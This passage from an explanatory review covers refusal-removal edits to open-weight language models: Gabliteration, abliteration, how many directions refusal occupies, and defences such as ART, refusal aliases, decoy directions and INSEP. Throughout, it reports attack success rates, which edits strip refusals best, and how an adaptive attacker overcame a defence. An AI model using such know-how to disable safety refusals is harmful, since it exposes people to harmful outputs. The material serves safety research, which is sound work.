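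Gemma's political lean moved from −19.3% to almost exactly neutral. According to *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer planned to measure political lean separately from the UGI score, based on the Political Compass test. Gülmez acknowledges that the shift is significant, but concludes a few lines later that the same results show no loss of "ideological stability". The edit may have changed the model's opinions, or it may have damaged the 1B model so that its answers are closer to random. Nanbeige4 also moved to the right, while Qwen3 4B Instruct moved to the left, so the results show no consistent political effect.

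### What the released models contain

Gülmez was releasing gabliterated models months before the paper came out in December 2025. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 0.6B gabliterated Dev* (2025) dates an early development version to June 2025, and its *Josiefied Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 gabliterated v1* (2025) dates a JOSIEFIED version to August. According to the *JOSIEFIED Model Family* card, Gülmez also fine-tuned the JOSIEFIED models after editing them, so their benchmark scores can't show the effect of the edit alone. The current series began to appear in January 2026, the date given in Featherless AI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 gabliterated* (2026).

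Publishers on Hugging Face describe their models on pages called cards. Gülmez's cards for the January series list how each edit was made, and copies on mirror sites allow three of them to be compared with the paper.

The results on two of Gülmez's model cards, both titled *Gabliterated Model Series*, match the paper's. Qwen3 4B Instruct has 4 refusals in 100 and a KL divergence of 0.2522, and Sky-High-Hermes has 2 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.0992. But both edits used one direction rather than several, and the Sky-High-Hermes edit also used a fixed choice of layer instead of the paper's selection procedure.

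These two models have the largest advantages over abliteration, Qwen3 4B Instruct in refusals and Sky-High-Hermes in KL divergence. Gülmez concludes from the comparison that "multi-directional weight modification is critical for stable behavioral control", but both results apparently came from editing a single direction, so extra directions can't explain the improvement over the baseline.

The third card, the *Gabliterated Model Series* card for Qwen3 0.6B, does list three directions, but that edit used a fixed choice of layer and did not vary in strength between layers. Its results, 5 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.0591, differ from the paper's 3 and 0.0127, so the paper probably describes another version of the model. None of the three cards describes an edit that clearly combines the paper's three claimed innovations, which are several directions, automatic layer selection and varying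 strength.

All three model cards describe a series of models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, but the largest model with a UGI score in the paper has 4B.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently tested Gabliteration, although Gülmez has published the software. Young describes the method without testing it. A rival model's card, as summarised by Featherless AI, lists the gabliterated Qwen3 4B Instruct at 4 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.2522. Both numbers match Gülmez's exactly, so the card's author probably copied them. The card reports 3 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.0792 for the rival model, so by these measures at least one other method removed refusals about as well while changing the model less.

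### Side effects where nothing is refused

Refusal counts and KL divergence would not reveal a change in how a model makes ordinary decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model, both edited by the same publisher. The models received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the coming week. Each model made five predictions per stock in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400.

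The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Abliteration still made the models more optimistic. The share of predictions that a stock would rise was 12.2 percentage points higher for Gemma and 7.4 points higher for Qwen after the edit. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis in advance. The market's rise over most of the period can't explain the difference, because the edited and unedited models were given the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

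On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited Gemma was 0.008 less confident than the original, while the edited Qwen was 0.109 more confident. If the edit simply made models bolder, both should have become more confident. When asked to admit a weakness in their own prediction, both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty than the originals did. Fafuła settled on the word list only after the run, and so treats this result as exploratory.

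The edited models always followed the required answer format, and on Qwen the other instruction-following checks showed no loss. A test that measured only ability could therefore have missed the change. None of the models showed any skill at predicting the market.

Fafuła used one task in one language, Polish, and the optimism may reflect a general tendency to be agreeable. The publisher's exact editing procedure isn't fully public. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. The edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that model's results and collect them again.

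The study didn't include Gabliteration, whose edits may do less of this kind of damage if they are weaker or confined to fewer layers. Gülmez's measurements can't show whether they do, and the change in Gemma's political lean is a reason to check.

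## Does it matter, for attack or defence, whether refusal has several directions?

Gabliteration assumes that refusal occupies several directions and that an edit should therefore remove several. Gülmez's results can't test this assumption, because the two models with the largest advantages apparently came from single-direction edits. Other researchers have studied it more directly. Whether refusal has several directions also matters to developers, because a defence that protects one direction may not protect the others.

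### Evidence for several directions

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by averaging hidden states. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent, which adjusts a candidate direction in small steps according to its effect on the model. According to Young's summary, they found "concept cones" of refusal with several dimensions. A cone contains every direction made by adding a few basis directions in any positive proportions, so if refusal forms a cone, it has no unique direction.

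Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so removing one direction can change how far a later hidden state lies along another. SVD makes Gabliteration's directions perpendicular, but they aren't necessarily separate causes of refusal.

Piras and colleagues (2026) derived several refusal directions by fitting a self-organising map to the hidden states of harmful prompts. The map is a small grid of points that spread through the data until each settles near a local cluster, and each point yields its own refusal direction. The method generalises the difference in means. According to Young, they report that removing several of these directions works better than removing one. This supports Gabliteration only indirectly, because its later SVD directions may reflect the variety of the prompts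 rather than refusal.

### Eleven directions with similar effects

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports several directions, but concludes they work much like a single control. The researchers computed one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. The other five concerned requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities, lack information, have no definite answer, or look harmful but aren't.

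In Gemma 2 9B, many of these directions were far apart. The cosine between two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was −0.06 for incomplete requests and harmless requests that look harmful, and 0.40 for crime and incomplete requests, but 0.92 for hate speech and crime.

The researchers then added each direction to the hidden states while the models answered 200 prompts, half of which the unaltered models refused. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. For example, one direction made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it give short expressions of confusion.

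Part of this similarity comes from steering so strongly that the model refuses almost everything. At a weaker setting, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. On Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception and had almost no effect on the refusal rate.

To explain the similarity, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Even the least similar pair of lists shared 731 features in Gemma, which supports the idea of a common core. (The paper also reports at least 878 features common to all 11 lists, which is impossible if some pairs share fewer.)

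### What the removal experiments leave unexplained

The results are less consistent when the researchers remove directions instead of adding them. On Gemma, removing any one of 10 of the 11 directions turned at most 4% of refusals into answers, and removing the other turned 14%. Yet in the paper's main results, removing a single direction, supposedly built from an even mix of all 11 kinds of refusal, turned 81% of refusals into answers on Gemma, 70% on Llama 3 8B and 87% on Qwen 7B.

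The appendix doesn't support that description. Evenly mixed directions averaged only 35% to 46% over five samples. The higher figures match the best results from other ways of choosing the prompts, so they are weak evidence that mixing the categories captures a shared core.

The choice of prompts had a large effect that the paper doesn't explain. On Gemma, a direction from one set of 32 harmful prompts turned 1.8% of refusals into answers, while a direction from another 32 in the same dataset turned 76%. This is puzzling because the researchers found that directions from different small samples were nearly the same in this model.

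They also never tested whether removing several directions at once would suppress the remaining refusals. Many of those refusals had little to do with safety, such as a model saying it can't transcribe a missing recording, so they aren't necessarily evidence of a second safety mechanism. Removing the best single direction from Gemma eliminated 97% of refusals in the safety group, which included the harmless requests that look harmful, but only 41% of the rest.

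### Several directions don't always require several removals

Suppose, as a toy model, that each hidden state consists of three numbers and the model refuses when their sum exceeds a threshold. Harmless prompts lie at (0, 0, 0), fraud prompts at (1, 1, 0) and violence prompts at (1, 0, 1). The directions for fraud and violence have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so refusal has two dimensions here.

Adding either direction to a harmless prompt raises its sum to 2, which causes refusal whether the threshold is 1.5 or 0.5. Removing the first direction, by setting the first number to zero, lowers the sum for both kinds of harmful prompt from 2 to 1. The model then answers both if the threshold is 1.5, but still refuses both if it is 0.5. The directions are the same in the two cases, so only removing them shows the difference.

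Young compared single-direction and multi-directional edits on ten models. On average, the models still refused 52% of harmful prompts after a plain single-direction edit, 33% after the multi-directional edit, and 21% after a refined single-direction edit. The refined edit left fewer refusals than the multi-directional one on seven of the ten models.

The plain edit also lacked a refinement that the other two shared, so the extra refusal it left behind doesn't show that removing one direction is too little. Most of these figures come from a single run per model and method, and reruns can differ considerably. Still, they give no sign that an edit must remove several directions to work well.

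Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found a larger advantage for editing one direction on Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests, the model scored 0.80 after a single-direction edit and 0.20 after a multi-directional edit based on the method of Piras and colleagues. But on the same model, Young's multi-directional edit left fewer refusals than the plain single-direction one (12% against 21%). Neither study tested Gabliteration, and they used different implementations and measures, which apparently matter more here than the number of directions.

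### Are newer models harder to edit?

Newer safety training might spread refusal over more directions, which would make single-direction edits less effective. The developer of the method that doesn't estimate a direction claimed that older techniques increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases, using the same search budget and selection rule for every model.

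Each model answered the 972 harmful prompts that Young also used to check keyword counts, and WildGuard counted the refusals. Four public test sets supplied 772 of the prompts, and the other 200 came from Young's own collection of requests for malicious code. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number after an edit means the edited newer model refused more of the prompts than the edited older one.

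| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the edit without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusal did not become uniformly harder to remove. Only OLMo's increase in retained refusal after direction-based edits clearly exceeded run-to-run variation by both of Young's estimates. Gemma's small increase came entirely from the malicious-code prompts, where retained refusal rose by 49.3 points. On the public prompts, the newer Gemma kept 6.8 points less refusal than the older one.

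The OLMo pair best fits the idea that refusal has spread over more directions, because the direction-based edits became much less effective while the other method did not. On Olmo 3.1, the multi-directional edit also left less refusal (42%) than either single-direction edit (65% and 68%), though reruns alone could produce a gap that large. Young didn't measure how many directions refusal occupied, and the methods differ in other ways. Safety training can also change refusal without adding dimensions. In a 7B model Young cites, adversarial training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional.

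### Defences built for a different attack

Many defences for open-weight models aim to stop fine-tuning on harmful examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether such defences also protect against abliteration. Abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 79–98% of test prompts with these defences and 99% without them.

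These figures overstate what one edited model would do, because a prompt counted as a success if any of up to 96 edited versions answered it. But the comparison with the undefended model still shows little protection. Defences against fine-tuning try to prevent a model from learning harmful behaviour, whereas abliteration lets it use knowledge it already has.

One defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It did much better in another of the paper's experiments, where abliteration succeeded on only 26% of prompts from the same benchmark. That version of the model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, so some of its apparent safety may have come from lost ability.

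### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues (2025) delete the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. This adversarial training should keep refusal from depending on that direction alone. Young reports that it cut the success rate from 53% to 10% for attacks that remove the direction from Llama 3 8B.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a public version of the defended model and found a similar benefit, with the attack's success rate falling from 85.1% to 4.4%. But the model answered only 60.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 94.8%. The defence also did little against a more thorough attack, which had a success rate of 85.3%, compared with 88.7% without the defence.

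Kuo and colleagues proposed a related defence called ART, which abliterates the model during training and makes the abliterated version worse at producing harmful answers. On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from 0%.

Extended-refusal fine-tuning, described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah et al., 2025), trains models on longer refusals that explain why a request is harmful. This spreads the refusal signal over many tokens instead of concentrating it in a short opening phrase. Abliteration lowered the refusal rates of these models by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 points for unprotected models.

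That test used directions computed from differences in means, so it doesn't show whether the defence works against multi-directional edits. Neither Brugere and colleagues nor Muhamed and colleagues included the defence in their comparisons, so they provide no independent estimate of how much it worsens a model in ordinary use.

### Making the direction harder to find

Refusal aliases, a defence Truong proposed in August 2026, disguise the refusal signal. The defence changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they produce a small random vector, the alias, instead of the refusal signal. It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that later layers respond to the alias much as they did to the signal.

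Truong scored how much refusal a model retains, with higher scores meaning more refusal. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it, while Gemma 2 9B scored −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it. The defended Gemma had scored 7.2 before the attack, so it still lost much of its refusal.

The edits also lowered Gemma's mathematics score on GSM8K much more (from 56.2% to 33.6%) than Llama's (from 70.2% to 68.8%). Truong's main experiments tested only single-direction edits.

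In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues proposed decoy directions, a defence that leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger decoy signal. It repurposes a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. On harmful prompts, these neurons write large vectors perpendicular to the refusal direction. The difference in means then points mostly towards the decoy, so abliteration removes the decoy and leaves refusal largely intact.

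For an edit that removes k directions, the paper proves a bound on how much those directions can overlap with refusal:

overlap ≤ s/(σₖ − ρ)

Here s is the strength of the refusal signal outside the decoys, ρ is the strength of everything outside the decoys, and σₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy pattern. The bound applies when σₖ is greater than ρ. If s = 1, ρ = 2 and σ₁ = 12, the overlap with a single removed direction is at most 0.1. To protect against the removal of four directions, the same total decoy energy is split equally among four patterns. Each then has a strength of 12/√4 = 6, which raises the bound to 0.25. The theorem limits overlap but doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

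The decoys reduced the success of standard single-direction removal to below 10% in six model families. On Llama 3 8B, success fell from 85.1% to 1.8%, although an attacker who adapted to the defence reached 65%. Performance in ordinary use fell modestly. The MMLU score dropped from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered dropped from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further adjustment raised that share to 99.2%.

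Muhamed and colleagues tested edits that remove several directions. In one experiment with simpler decoys, attacks succeeded 4% of the time when they removed one direction and 39% when they removed 16. In another, more varied decoys lowered the success rate of 16-direction attacks from 5% to 2%, but raised that of one-direction attacks from 10% to 27%. The success rate of 16-direction attacks against the simpler decoys differed between the two experiments (39% and 5%), perhaps because the setups differed. The second experiment still suggests that protecting against the removal of many directions can weaken protection against the removal of one.

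### Low harm can mean a broken model

Brugere and colleagues proposed INSEP, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in their means, while preserving its answers and refusals. INSEP measures the separation between the two groups as the squared gap between their averages along that direction, divided by the sum of their variances. For example, if the averages are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, the separation is 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 4.2 and 3.8 with the same variances reduces it to 0.08.

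They compared INSEP with six other defences. The table shows results for four defences on Qwen2.5 7B. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and "direct answers" is the share of responses that answer the question.

| Defence | Harm, one direction removed | Harm, several removed | Direct answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 98.7 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.60 | 98.8 | 78.2 |
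| ART | 0.16 | 0.32 | 96.6 | 77.7 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.06 | 52.7 | 66.3 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 99.5 | 78.3 |

Models with adversarial training or ART resisted the multi-directional edit less well than models with no defence. Refusal aliases appear to protect well against both edits, but nearly half of the responses from the model with aliases didn't answer the question. When asked about making a replica document for a prank, one model with aliases wrote a garbled, repetitive document heading.

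INSEP kept harm low without this damage, and had the highest average score across eight models on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. But its developers ran the comparison, used the other defences' published default settings, and mostly estimated the attack directions from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data. Tuning improved most of the defences, but none of the tuned alternatives matched INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B.

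### Can Gabliteration make models more robust?

Gülmez hopes that work of this kind will help developers build more robust models. Attacks can contribute to defences. ART, for example, uses abliteration in training. Gabliteration would contribute something new only if it exposed weaknesses that single-direction edits miss. The closest test of this is by Muhamed and colleagues, who also applied SVD to differences between harmful and harmless prompts, but their figures for 16 directions are inconsistent.

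Researchers would then need to train a model against Gabliteration and show that it resists other edits better than a model trained against ordinary abliteration. The more robust model would also have to keep its abilities and still answer harmless requests. Even then, developers would have to add the defence before releasing a model, because it can't protect copies of the original weights that people have already downloaded.
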